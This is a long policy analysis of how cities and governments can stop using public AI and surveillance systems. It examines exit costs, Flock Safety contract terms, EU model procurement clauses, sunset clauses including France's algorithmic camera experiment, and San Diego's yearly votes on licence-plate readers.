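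Considering a longer period does not help if the decision-maker bears none of the harm. Suppose the $0.3m net loss consists of $0.5m in losses to claimants minus $0.2m in savings to the agency. An agency that considers only its own budget sees a gain every year and will never choose to stop using the system. Giving the decision to a body that answers to claimants would affect the outcome more than any change in the period considered.

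To see what reforms do, we can divide the $1m into $0.3m still owed under the contract, $0.3m for retraining staff, $0.2m for converting records, and $0.2m for reconnecting other services and informing the public.

| Reform | Leaving cost | Council with a two-year view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1.0m | Keeps the score |
| Right to leave without paying the rest of the contract | $0.7m | Keeps the score |
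| The same right, plus records in a common format | $0.5m | Ends the score |
| Permission expires unless the council renews it | $1.0m | Renews if it votes; the score ends if it does not |

An expiry date changes what happens if the council does nothing, but not the cost of removing the system, so a council that votes still faces a $1m bill. If permission lapses by accident, the city pays that bill without having planned for it. A date can lower the cost indirectly if it falls on the day the contract ends, or if managers expect a real decision and so keep staff practised at working without the system. The first two reforms in the table lower the cost directly, and most other ways of doing so are in the supplier's contract.

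### Dependence as a sign of usefulness

People may rely on a system because it works, as hospitals rely on electricity, so dependence alone is no argument against it. In the worked example, if the score did $0.3m more good than harm each year, every council would keep it, and a city without it would want to buy it. The test is therefore whether the city would adopt the system today, at today's price, if it did not already have it. The cost of removal cannot settle this, because it can be the same for a harmful system and a useful one.

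Switching a system off for a month is a misleading test of how much it helps. Suppose doctors in the Polish centres found adenomas in 30% of colonoscopies with the software (an invented figure). That would be 7.6 points above their rate without it after it was introduced (22.4%), but only 1.6 points above their rate before it was introduced (28.4%). The other 6 points would make up for a decline that the software itself may have caused.

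In September 2026, the city council of Richmond, California, delayed approving licence-plate cameras and asked for data on whether they solve crimes. Police warned that the delay could leave them without working cameras by the end of the year (Umanzor, 2026, *City council wants proof that license-plate readers solve crimes*). The police may be right that they would miss the cameras, but that reflects how they work now, and the council was asking what the cameras achieve. If the data show that the cameras solved crimes that other methods would not have, the dependence is a good reason to keep them.

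### What the supplier's contract adds to the cost

Much of the cost of leaving an AI system is set in the contract, before the system starts. The total value of British public AI contracts grew by more than 800% between 2018 and 2025, according to Mackenzie-Gray Scott, which means many agencies have only recently accepted terms that will bind them for years. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, notes that some contracts last a decade or more.

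Flock Safety's terms differ from customer to customer. The Berkeley board received the company's proposed master agreement less than 27 hours before the meeting where it had to discuss the agreement, and found several terms that the police had not disclosed in their reports to the council. Flock's contract with Bellevue, Kentucky, signed in December 2025, has a similar structure but important differences.

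**Length and renewal.** Bellevue's contract runs for 24 months at $21,600 a year and continues only if someone gives notice at least 30 days before it ends. Under Flock Safety's order form for Monroe, Washington, the contract renews automatically unless the city or the company gives notice by that deadline. If Monroe's staff miss the date, the city owes at least another year's fees, which are $66,000 at the listed price.

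A contract is easiest to leave when its term ends, because the buyer doesn't need an exit clause. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that the council of Albany, California, rejected a smaller replacement contract with another supplier three days before its Flock contract expired in September 2026.

A **termination for convenience** clause lets a customer leave a contract without giving a reason. The Berkeley board found no such clause in the city's proposed agreement with Flock. The city could leave early only if Flock became insolvent, closed, or committed a "material breach" and failed to fix it within 30 days. The agreement did not define "material breach". If an illegal sharing setting counted as one, Flock could switch it off within the 30 days and keep the contract. Flock could also leave if a scandal or indictment involving the city threatened Flock's reputation, but Berkeley had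 no matching right.

A **non-appropriation** clause ends a contract when the elected body provides no money for it. Bellevue can leave this way with 30 days' notice and no penalty, which gives its council nearly the same power as a convenience clause, as long as it is willing to cut the cameras from the budget. A city that stopped funding Flock and then bought similar cameras elsewhere might face a dispute. The Berkeley board's list of ways the city can exit does not include this right.

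A contract clause's heading can mislead. In the 2024 contract between Fort Bend County, Texas, and Flock, the section titled "Termination for Convenience" allows the county to terminate "at any time, and without penalty if County fails to budget sufficient funds". This could mean that the county may terminate whenever it likes but avoids a penalty only if it fails to budget enough money, or that it may terminate only in that case.

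**Early-exit fees and equipment.** Insight (2023), a reseller, quoted Troy, Michigan, about $140,000 for two years and noted that Flock required a fee for early termination, but did not state the amount. Without it, a city cannot compare the cost of leaving with the cost of staying. A city may also be unable to take down the cameras itself. Flock owns the ones in Bellevue, forbids the city to move them, and promises to remove them within a "commercially reasonable" period after the contract ends. In Eugene, Oregon, the Berkeley board reports, Flock reactivated a camera that police had ordered it to shut down, and police learned of this from a community member.

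Flock deletes Bellevue's footage after 30 days, and the city must download anything it wants to keep. When the contract ends, each side must return or destroy the other's confidential information. Neither rule covers the data that Flock derives from the footage.

**Derived data.** Section 4.3 lets Flock remove identifying details from a city's records and use the result indefinitely to train machine-learning software and develop other products. The Berkeley board objected that this right continues after the contract ends, and that plate scans with times and places are easy to trace back to people. Bellevue's contract defines anonymised data as data that can no longer identify anyone, even indirectly, and a record that met this standard would do a driver little harm. But Flock does the anonymising, by "commercially available standards", and Bellevue has no right to inspect the result. Bellevue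 could argue that the licence ends with the contract, because section 4 is not listed among the sections that survive termination, although the licence is "perpetual".

If another company buys Flock, section 11.3 lets Flock transfer the agreement to the buyer without asking the city. Bellevue's version gives both parties this right, but in practice it helps only Flock, because cities aren't sold. The Berkeley board warned that years of plate scans would go to the new owner. But where Flock deletes footage after 30 days, a buyer would receive about a month of identifiable records, along with everything Flock had anonymised.

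**Silent software changes.** Section 2.4 lets Flock make any update it considers necessary, including one that makes its products more competitive. The Berkeley board says this clause let Flock silently switch on wider searches in Mountain View. The evidence doesn't establish this for the statewide setting, because Flock could not tell police how it came to be on. In Bellevue's version, updates will not "materially change any terms" of the agreement, but a new default for sharing might not change any written term. Any compensation would be small, since Berkeley's proposed agreement capped Flock's liability at the previous year's fees, roughly $65,000 to $80,000 per programme.

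### Model clauses

The Berkeley board asked the council to delay its vote and require nine amendments. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which public bodies may attach to their contracts, address some of the same issues.

| Subject | Berkeley board's amendments | EU model clauses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving early | On reasonable notice, without proving a breach; also if Flock breaks the law | No provision |
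| Data when the contract ends | Flock deletes everything, including anonymised data, and certifies this in writing | Supplier hands over usage logs; on request, hands over the public body's data in a common file format or destroys it and gives evidence |
| Supplier's own use of the data | Only to deliver the service, and only until the contract ends | Only to perform the contract, unless an annex allows more |
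| New owner | City must consent in writing | No provision |
| Software changes | City must consent in writing to changes in data access or sharing | Supplier reassesses the system after a substantial modification; public body may audit it then, or once a year |
| Penalties | Minimum fines, outside the liability cap | Supplier is in default if it misses the deadline for fixing faults found in an audit |

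The EU clauses would cut the cost of moving records but do little about money still owed. The European Commission (2023) acknowledged in an earlier draft that they are not a full contract and leave out matters such as payment and liability. In the critical review *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells considers the 2025 update minor and finds the official commentary unhelpful on how to fit the clauses into a complete contract. A public body that copied the clauses into an agreement like Berkeley's could recover its data and still be unable to leave. One optional clause makes switching easier by letting another company use the supplier's own data sets to develop the system further.

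The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies, drafted standard clauses that members can add to their existing privacy and security terms to give agencies "more teeth" on AI. Shared wording should help small cities most, because a supplier loses little by refusing an amendment from Bellevue alone but loses many customers by refusing the same clause everywhere.

Suppliers may still refuse. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or end them. But Oakland's council obtained significant amendments before it approved a Flock contract, according to the Berkeley board. The board told Berkeley's council that a city has the most bargaining power before it signs. A city regains some of that power when the contract comes up for renewal. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to require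 a fact sheet on the system from the supplier at the first purchase and again at renewal, and a city could reopen the exit terms then.

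## Sunset clauses and permission that ends on a fixed date

When a city's contract for an AI system ends, the city can renegotiate with its supplier, but its police or welfare agency usually keeps its permission to use that kind of system. A sunset clause ends that permission on a fixed date unless the council or parliament that gave it votes to renew it.

Legislators have used sunset clauses for centuries. By the mid-1770s, most colonial legislatures in America had standing committees to report on the renewal of temporary laws, according to Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007). In the first US Congress, James Madison argued that an import tax should have an end date, and he won the debate.

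### What ends on the date

Public bodies attach dates to AI systems in several ways, which differ in what happens if nobody acts.

| Arrangement | What happens on the date | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset clause | The permission ends | Use must stop |
| Review clause | Somebody must examine the system | Use continues |
| Pilot | The trial period ends | Use stops only if the permission covers nothing beyond the trial |
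| Moratorium | A temporary ban ends | Use becomes lawful |
| Contract end date | The supplier's duty to provide the service ends, or the contract renews itself | The agency keeps its permission and may buy again |

Under a review clause, permission continues even if the review is critical, late or never carried out. A moratorium also favours those who want to use the technology, because use becomes legal again when the ban expires. If a city bans police use of facial recognition for two years and then forgets about it, the police may start using it, so campaigners who accept a moratorium accept that the ban will end unless the city renews it. Residents can't tell much from the word "pilot" alone about whether a programme will end automatically. Mountain View's licence plate readers began as a pilot programme, but the council still had to vote to remove them.

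Some sunset clauses are conditional, so whether the permission ends depends on an evaluation. The wording determines what happens if nobody does the evaluation. If permission to use a fraud score ends "if the evaluation finds that it does not work", an agency that never commissions the evaluation can keep using the score. If the permission ends "unless the evaluation finds that it works", the same agency has to stop.

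The end date can also be hard to find out. In July 2026 French legislators agreed on a police experiment with software that searches plate-reader data for vehicle movements that suggest organised crime or theft. Under the text published by the lower house of parliament (Assemblée nationale, 2026), the experiment can run for three years from the day a government decree takes effect. The government chooses that day, and the same article keeps the decree secret.

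### A nine-member council and a mayor's veto

If a nine-member council needs five votes to pass any motion, one member is ill, and the other eight split four to four over the city's plate readers, any motion about them fails, as with the two seven-member councils described earlier. The cameras therefore stay if they have an ordinary permission and are removed if they have one with a sunset clause.

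When all nine council members vote, the sunset clause makes no difference, because five votes are enough to keep or remove the cameras with or without it. It matters when members are absent or abstain, when nobody puts the question on the agenda, or when a mayor can veto the council's decisions.

Suppose a nine-member council needs six votes to override a mayor's veto. Under an ordinary permission, if the council votes 5–4 to end the cameras, a mayor who likes them can veto the motion and keep them running with only four supporters on the council. Under a sunset clause, the permission ends unless at least five members vote to renew it, so this mayor has nothing to veto. A mayor who dislikes the cameras gains power from the clause, because she can veto a 5–4 vote to renew, and supporters then need a sixth vote to keep the cameras.

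| The mayor | Ordinary permission, nine voting | Sunset clause, nine voting | Ordinary permission, eight voting | Sunset clause, eight voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has no veto | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Uses the veto to keep the cameras | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Uses the veto to remove the cameras | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

When the first Congress debated the import tax, some members thought an end date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Another member, Elbridge Gerry, replied that without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal.

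A sunset clause also ends permission for useful systems, so a city could lose a good fraud check because one councillor missed the renewal vote. Legislators can prevent this with a short extension. In late 2005, the US Congress could not agree on the future of expiring provisions in the USA PATRIOT Act, which had widened surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, so it briefly extended them. It renewed most of them in March 2006. But repeated short extensions can keep a temporary permission in force for years.

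### Inertia, learning and the duty to make the case

Supporters of sunset clauses argue that legislatures often leave a permission in place because changing it would require them to act. They add that people learn what a system does by using it, so a later decision should be better informed. They think those who want the permission to continue should have to make the case for it, and that the approaching end date will make legislators look at what everyone has learned.

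Gersen writes that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens by default, but that this difference is remarkably important because passing any law takes so much effort. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Some members proposed making the ban permanent, but Congress let it lapse, so its opponents never had to win a vote to repeal it.

An end date does not always overcome inertia, though. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1787 that this would make Congress debate regularly whether to keep an army, and that the opposition would use each debate to warn the public of any danger. Congress has kept renewing the funding, and the United States has a very large army.

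Gersen finds Hamilton's assumption plausible but unproven. A legislature that would refuse to renew a clearly harmful law might well repeal it too. Legislators may also pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one, or examine its renewal less carefully. If they do, a series of temporary laws could keep a bad policy in force longer than one permanent law would.

An end date can also make a policy look cheaper than it is. In 2017 Congress cut income taxes for individuals until December 2025. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports that the act's expiry dates reduced its projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Budget watchdogs complained that this hid the true cost because a later Congress would probably extend the cuts, and in July 2025 Congress made most of them permanent. A police department that expects to extend a one-year trial could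 similarly quote a council the price of the first year alone.

All of these are famous American cases, so they do not show how often legislatures renew laws out of habit.

**How much a council can learn by the end date** depends on what it wants to know. Suppose a town has 200 burglaries a year, and its plate readers prevent 20 of them. The yearly count typically varies by about 14 by chance alone, so a fall of 20 after the cameras arrive is weak evidence that they worked. To have even a 50% chance of a statistically significant result, the town would have to compare almost four years with the cameras to almost four years without them.

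Leaving a system gets harder in the meantime. In the earlier example of a harmful fraud score, a council that looks two years ahead will stop using the score only during the first 20 months. A sunset after four years would give the council its evidence about burglaries, but by then the council might depend too much on the system to act on it. Ten similar towns could get the same evidence by pooling their figures and comparing about five months with the cameras to the same months before.

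Errors show up much sooner than effects on crime. In the imaginary town where the score flagged 500 claimants and 380 of them were honest, an official who checked the first hundred flags would have found about 76 mistakes. A council could therefore set an early date for a decision about errors and ask for evidence about crime at a later renewal.

When permission is due to expire, those who want to renew it must make the case. Underhill and Ayres explain that legislative momentum at a sunset favors removing the law. Placing this burden on the agency and the supplier of an AI system seems fair, because they hold the records. But the agency also has paid staff who can prepare the case and a supplier eager to help. Underhill and Ayres expect people who benefit from a new law, or come to rely on it, to join the effort to renew it, and an embedded AI system has many such people.

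A supplier who cannot count on renewal may also charge more. In Franklin, Ohio, the option to leave before five years would have cost the city $6,000 a year. That is small compared with the damage from being unable to leave a harmful system, but the city would still have had to find the money.

The most doubtful part of the argument is the assumption that legislators will use what they have learned. Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, an Israeli law professor, concluded from a 2018 study of temporary laws in Israel that an end date helps legislators make better-informed laws only if they design the temporary law for that purpose, for example by saying in advance what they want to find out.

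### Whether an end date wins over opponents

Politicians also use end dates to get laws passed. A councillor who would reject permanent licence plate readers may accept them for two years, because she knows she can object again when the term ends. Underhill and Ayres cite an earlier study of the US Congress, which suggests that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. But sponsors choose which bills get a clause, so those bills may differ in other ways that affect their chances.

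Underhill and Ayres tested the idea with a randomised experiment in autumn 2019. Each of 1,639 American adults read a description of one proposed law and rated their support for it. The law concerned either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those with low incomes. Its content was liberal, conservative or neutral, and it had no end date, a fixed end date, or an end date that depended on an evaluation. About 90 people read each of the 18 versions.

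End dates did not raise support overall. They raised it for conservative laws, because liberals were more willing to accept one that would expire, but not for liberal laws. Conservatives gave the sponsors of liberal laws with end dates slightly more credit for good intentions, but did not support those laws any more. Liberals who read a conservative law with an end date were also more confident that a future Congress would change it if it proved ineffective. Underhill and Ayres call this difference in support a "sucker" effect, since one side compromises and gets nothing in return.

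Participants were randomly assigned to read one version, so the finding of no overall effect is fairly secure for these two topics. The difference between liberals and conservatives rests on smaller groups, and Underhill and Ayres present their explanations for it as hypotheses formed after seeing the results. One is that liberals care more about measurable results and so expect more from a later review. The participants were members of the public judging health laws, and legislators bargaining over surveillance may behave differently. If they behave the same way, opponents of a camera network could drop their resistance in return for an end date and then lose the renewal vote.

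### The French experiment with algorithmic cameras

France has set an end date for algorithmic video surveillance three times. In these systems, AI software analyses live images from security cameras and alerts staff when it detects certain events, such as a fire or an abandoned bag. The law of 19 May 2023 on the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games allowed this as an experiment until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games ended. The authorities could use it at sports, leisure and cultural events that were especially exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety.

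| Date | Event | Permission runs until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 May 2023 | Law on the 2024 Games authorises the experiment | 31 March 2025 |
| 24 April 2025 | Constitutional Council strikes down an extension | Already expired |
| 2025–26 session | Law on the 2030 Winter Games revives the experiment | 31 December 2027 |
| 20 May 2026 | Senate debates a further extension, in article 19 of the "Ripost" security bill | 31 December 2027 |
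| June 2026 | Law committee of the National Assembly deletes article 19 | 31 December 2027 |
| 20 July 2026 | Joint committee of both houses agrees a text that includes article 19 | 31 December 2027 |
| 21 July 2026 | National Assembly adopts the bill by 351 votes to 179 | 31 December 2027 |
| 14 August 2026 | Constitutional Council upholds most of the law | 31 December 2030, once the law takes effect |

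The official evaluation committee criticised the technology's effectiveness and usefulness, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that campaigns against the cameras. Paul Molac, a deputy from a small independent group, called the committee's findings very mixed in *Amendement N°CL268* (2026). In the final debate, the Socialist deputy Sacha Houlié said the software had mistaken car headlights for fires and homeless people for abandoned parcels, according to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral 2e séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026* (2026). In the same debate, the Green deputy Pouria Amirshahi said the Council of State, which advises the government on its bills, had found the technology's practical value very uneven.

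When a committee of the Assemblée nationale discussed the bill on the 2030 Games, one deputy who supported the trial argued that it should continue because the 2023 law had come too late for a proper test of the algorithms. That is a fair point, since weak results from a short trial may reflect its length more than the software. The deputy also approved of an end date before the 2030 Games, saying that an experiment was not meant to go on for ever.

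In early 2025 the French Parliament added an extension of the surveillance to a bill on security in public transport. The Constitutional Council, which can strike down provisions before a law takes effect, removed the extension on 24 April. Amendments at first reading must have some link, even an indirect one, with the bill, and the Council found none. It did not rule on whether the surveillance was justified. La Quadrature du Net (2025) cites the decision in a later submission to the Council.

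By then the permission had already expired, and it stayed expired for at least six months. The sunset clause and a rule about amendments together stopped the experiment, although nobody in Parliament had decided that the evaluation justified stopping it.

The government got its extension of the trial through the law on the 2030 Winter Games. Accounts of the end date differ because a deputy in committee spoke of a trial ending in 2028, while the law Parliament passed set 31 December 2027. Both dates fall before the Games, which were the reason given for the extension.

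Within months the government wanted three more years of the camera experiment. Article 19 of the Ripost bill, a broad bill on everyday security problems such as illegal raves and street racing, extended and widened the experiment. The Sénat (2026) debated the article on 20 May. On 18 June Molac tabled an amendment to delete it, arguing that Parliament had only just renewed the experiment and that it was too early to do so again. He never moved the amendment, but the committee deleted the article anyway.

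In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the government then proposed restoring it with a new end date of 31 December 2030. Green deputies tried to keep the date at 2027, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown the cameras to be effective. Socialist deputies proposed the same change and pointed to the results already known. Neither group succeeded, and the joint committee's text has the 2030 date.

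RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August. The provision survived and is now article 50, because the final law is numbered differently from the bill.

### What repeated renewal did to the experiment

The French permission first ran for 22 months. With one gap, the experiment can now continue until more than seven years after it began, and each extension has come well before the public could see how the previous one had worked. When the Assembly voted in July 2026, the existing permission still had 17 months left. An end date is supposed to force a decision when evidence is available, and a parliament that renews this early decides before then.

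The latest renewal also expanded where the software can be used, although the government had presented its amendment as a continuation that strictly kept the experiment's purposes. In addition to the events already covered, the law now includes buildings and sites open to the public that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister draws up the list of these places.

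The law has also loosened the time limit on local permission. According to La Quadrature du Net, a local authorisation used to last a few weeks but can now last three months, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The group argues that surveillance of a site could become almost permanent. A site permanently exposed to a threat would qualify for renewal every three months, so the short permits would do little to limit the cameras there.

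On 21 July, after four small drafting changes, deputies held a single final vote on the whole bill, so this vote did not isolate the cameras either. Molac told the Assembly that yet another extension of algorithmic surveillance made such cameras a normal part of daily life, and that his group's reservations had led several members not to support the bill. Most of the group still voted for it because it also contained measures they wanted. The 351 votes therefore do not show how many deputies wanted the cameras.

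La Quadrature du Net describes this history as a "strategy of small steps", in which each extension is too modest to provoke a real public debate. Émeline K/Bidi, a deputy who opposed the bill, said that the Council of State had warned about measures that governments first justify by urgency and then gradually make permanent without assessing them. Laurent Nuñez, the interior minister, defended the extension, calling algorithmic video an indispensable tool and telling deputies that the experiment should last longer and cover more.

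One can also read the case as a sunset clause working as intended. Parliament had to return to the subject repeatedly, opponents had a public platform each time, and an elected majority chose to continue. A sunset clause gives opponents another vote, which they can lose. But a majority that wants a system can also ignore a poor evaluation, because the clause does not require it to respond to the findings. In France, the evaluation gave opponents good arguments, but these arguments did not change the expiry date.

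### Sunset clauses for other public AI systems

Proposals for AI in cities, such as Mushkani's, already include fixed decision points. Some American cities require a yearly council vote on surveillance technology, which works differently from a single end date and has its own record. The French case suggests what a council should add to an end date if it wants the renewal to be a real decision:

- The agency publishes its evaluation at least three months before the vote, and the council may not renew without it.
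- Councillors vote on the system alone, separately from the budget or any other measure.
- A renewal keeps the existing terms, and any new place or use needs a fresh authorisation.
- The clause says what happens to stored data when the permission lapses, and whether staff may still search other agencies' databases.

The Ripost law's plate-reader experiment meets part of this standard. In the experiment's last six months, the government must send Parliament and the data protection authority a report that includes the quantity of data collected, the number of vehicle movements the software detected and the number of investigations that followed. The justice ministry must add an assessment of how useful the results were to criminal cases. This will give Parliament better figures than a general request for an evaluation would. But the law does not specify what result would end the experiment,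 and if Parliament renews the experiment as early as it renewed the cameras, the report will arrive after the decision.

Limiting renewals would help keep permissions from continuing indefinitely. A nine-member council could require five votes for the first renewal and six for any later one, or allow one renewal and then require supporters to submit a new proposal. Under the six-vote rule, four councillors can end a useful system against the wishes of the other five, harming the claimants or crime victims it helps.

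The majority that passes a sunset clause can usually rewrite it. Article 10 of the 2023 law set the end date of the French experiment, and Parliament changed that date by passing another law. A constitutional rule, which an ordinary majority could not change, stopped the extension in 2025. Like Parliament, a city council can change an end date it set in its own ordinance, so five members who want to keep the cameras can delete the date before it arrives. A date in the city's charter or in state law is much harder for them to remove.

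## Regular votes on whether a system stays in use

A fixed end date gives a council one deadline, which a majority can move. Some American cities instead review their surveillance technology every year. Their ordinances require a department to get the council's approval before using a technology and to report on it yearly afterwards. Many of these ordinances, including those of Oakland and Detroit, follow the Community Control Over Police Surveillance model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes the model's aim as basic democratic oversight of each police technology through public disclosure and council votes.

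San Diego's record is the most useful for judging regular votes, because its council approved licence-plate readers, renewed them and then ended their use between 2023 and 2026, all under one ordinance.

### From the impact report to the yearly report

San Diego's council adopted the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in August 2022 and has amended it since. Under the amended text, in the City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), a new technology goes through six steps:

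1. The department writes an impact report. It covers how the technology works, whom it may harm, what it costs, how other cities have fared with it and which alternatives the department considered.
2. The department drafts a use policy, a set of enforceable rules on who may use the technology, for what purposes, how long the data stay and who else may see them.
3. The department holds at least one public meeting in every council district where it will use the technology.
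4. The Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of volunteers, reviews both documents. It can support the proposal, support it with changes, object or take no position. If it does nothing for 90 days, the department can go to the council without its advice.
5. The council votes. It approves a technology by adopting the use policy, which it may amend first.
6. By 1 February each year, for as long as the technology is in use, the department reports on it. The report covers outside sharing, complaints, audits, breaches of the policy, software changes and cost. The board advises again, and the department returns to the council.

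The public meetings are more limited in practice than the text suggests. Police usually hold one meeting in a central place and broadcast it to other sites, where an officer answers questions, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026).

The use policy sets most of the terms of deployment, including purpose, data use and safeguards. The ordinance lists eleven things the policy must contain, but they do not include how long the permission lasts or how the city would stop using the technology. Those questions come up only in the yearly report.

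### What the council must find

The council may approve a technology only after it considers the board's advice and determines that:

- the benefits to the community outweigh the costs;
- the proposed use will safeguard civil rights and civil liberties;
- on the facts presented, no effective alternative has a lesser financial cost to the city and a lesser impact on civil rights or civil liberties.

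This puts the burden on the department, since a council that remains unsure about any of the three should refuse. But on its literal wording, the test of alternatives does not rule out a system when the less intrusive alternative costs more. San Diego's plate readers cost about $2 million a year. Suppose extra detectives could solve as many crimes without recording every passing driver. The test would require the council to refuse the cameras if the detectives cost $1.5 million a year, but not if they cost $2.5 million.

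The yearly review is less demanding and omits the test of alternatives. Section 210.0108(b) requires the board to advise whether the benefits of each approved technology outweigh its costs, whether civil rights and liberties are being safeguarded, and whether use should continue, cease or be modified to address concerns. The ordinance does not specify what the council must find in order to keep a technology, and refers only to the council deciding whether the use policies "should remain in effect, be modified, or be rescinded".

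### The default if nobody approves the yearly report

Local accounts often describe the yearly vote as a renewal. Times of San Diego (2025) reported that the council and the board must re-certify each technology every year. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) tells departments that the council will approve continued use.

But the ordinance lets a system stay in use if the council does not renew its permission. Section 210.0106(b)(4) keeps a use policy in effect until the council modifies it, and nothing in the ordinance ends the permission when a yearly report is late, rejected or never put to a vote.

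One narrow rule has the opposite default. If the council has not authorised an existing technology within four council meetings of first considering it, the city must stop using it until the council does. "Existing" means that the city had the technology, or a contract for it, before 9 September 2022. The rule therefore covers older equipment going through its first approval. It never applied to the plate readers, which the council approved in 2023. The count starts only when the council first considers the technology, so the rule does not affect equipment that never reaches the agenda.

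In its budget for the year from July 2025, the San Diego council changed the default for that year so that use of the plate readers would end unless the yearly report was approved, according to Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader* (2025), a message from Mayor Todd Gloria on the city's news site. Gloria listed the advisory board among the bodies whose approval was needed, but the cameras stayed on even though the board advised against continuing, so only the council's vote was binding.

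The December 2025 vote was 5–3 with one member absent. A motion in San Diego needs five votes, so this one would have failed 4–3 if one of the five had also been away. The cameras would then have kept running under the ordinance alone, with the yearly review formally unfinished, but they would have had to stop under the budget condition.

### San Diego's plate readers, from approval to renewal

San Diego switched off an earlier camera network before it had an ordinance. About a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors that would report on traffic and parking. The sustainability department proposed them, and police did not realise for more than a year that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. Officers began using the footage in 2018, residents protested, and the network was off by late summer 2020. This history comes from *The Flock fight was not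 a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, a group that works with immigrants and refugees. PANA belongs to the TRUST SD Coalition, which campaigned against both camera networks and for the ordinance.

The police then proposed cameras on 500 streetlights, combined with Flock's plate readers.

| Date | Body | Decision on the plate readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | Privacy Advisory Board | Recommends rejection |
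| 1 August 2023 | Council | Approves, 6–3 |
| 5 November 2025 | Privacy Advisory Board | Recommends that use cease until police meet its conditions |
| 9 December 2025 | Council | Continues use, 5–3 |
| 30 April 2026 | Privacy Advisory Board | Rejects continued use until police carry out its recommendations |
| 9 June 2026 | Council | Four members back cutting the contract from the budget, one too few |
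| 21 October 2026 | Council's budget committee | Votes unanimously to end use |
| 16 November 2026 | Council | Ends use, 7–0, two members absent |

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board opposed the police department's purchase of smart streetlights from the start. In a draft of its 2023 advice, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights with Automated License*, the board complained that police had not supplied critical information the ordinance required. The council approved the cameras anyway.

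The first yearly review of the license plate readers reached the council 28 months later. It covered the police report on 2024, so the council was judging some events almost two years after they happened. In one, dating from the system's installation, other California agencies could search the city's data for about three weeks because the supplier had "failed to shut off a switch", according to police quoted in OB Rag's *Council Committee Approves Reauthorization of License Plate Readers for San Diego Police* (2025). Mountain View's statewide search setting stayed on for over a year, so San Diego's checks did work faster.

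On 5 November 2025 the board advised the council to cease using the readers until police had met four conditions, set out in the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Amended 2025* (2025). Police had to:

- obtain a written statement from Flock that it had followed the use policy, had shared nothing beyond what police had reported and had suffered no breach;
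- have a qualified person review Flock's own audits, which nobody in the city appeared to be reading;
- summarise residents' complaints in full and answer them;
- put in writing which security tasks belonged to the police and which to the city's IT department.

On the first condition, the board concluded that the city had no practical, independent way to confirm who had accessed the data, because Flock stores it on Amazon's servers. The city could ask for a signed assurance, which would give it someone to hold responsible if the assurance were false. The board also found that an audit report Flock had supplied did not cover privacy, which is an optional part of that kind of audit.

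The same evening, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board recommended that the council approve the police's revised use policy, on condition of further changes (*PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Revised ALPR*, 2025). Together, the two memos amount to a request for a pause and better terms, not for permanent removal.

Police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's dozens of recommendations, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). Police Chief Scott Wahl told the council that his department had expanded its audits, improved public reporting and tightened its rules on sharing.

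The case for the cameras rested on police results. Gloria credited them with more than 420 arrests since December 2023 and with help in a third of the city's homicide investigations in 2024, including four cases that he said police could not otherwise have solved. Those four cases are the most useful evidence, but the number is small and is the city's own estimate. He also noted that vehicle theft had fallen by 20%, but did not compare San Diego with cities that had no readers. The board had asked for this sort of context, pointing out that a count of homicides in which the readers assisted means little without the total.

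Hundreds of people spoke at the San Diego council meeting on 9 December, most of them against the license plate readers, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). Councilmember Raul Campillo answered that the policy protected data better than most people's phones did. The council allowed the cameras to stay in use, but the next day its president, Joe LaCava, and his deputy, Kent Lee, asked police to look for other suppliers. In their memo, *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia* (2025), they cited a "significant shift at the federal level" and residents' worries about Flock in particular. Flock's deal with the city was an addendum to a contract with Ubicquia, which supplied the streetlight cameras.

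### The reversal of 2026

The board reviewed the readers again on 30 April 2026. According to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026), it voted unanimously this time to reject their continued use until police fully addressed its recommendations, and chose that wording to stress the system's risks. In June, four councilmembers tried to remove the $2 million contract from the budget but fell one vote short, Voice of San Diego reported.

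*Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly supported the contract, announced on 13 October that he wanted to end it, becoming the fifth vote against it. He cited fear among immigrants, saying that many people worried Flock cameras were helping the Trump administration's immigration crackdown and that he wanted his neighbours to feel safe. Eight days later, the council's budget committee voted to end the use of the readers.

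On the day of the committee vote, police said that officers would no longer be able to choose "other" as their reason for a search, according to *San Diego police will no longer use "other" as reason for searching* (Hargrove and Balc, 2026). Requiring a reason is a common safeguard, and this option had let officers meet the requirement without giving a reason. The change came almost three years after the system began operating.

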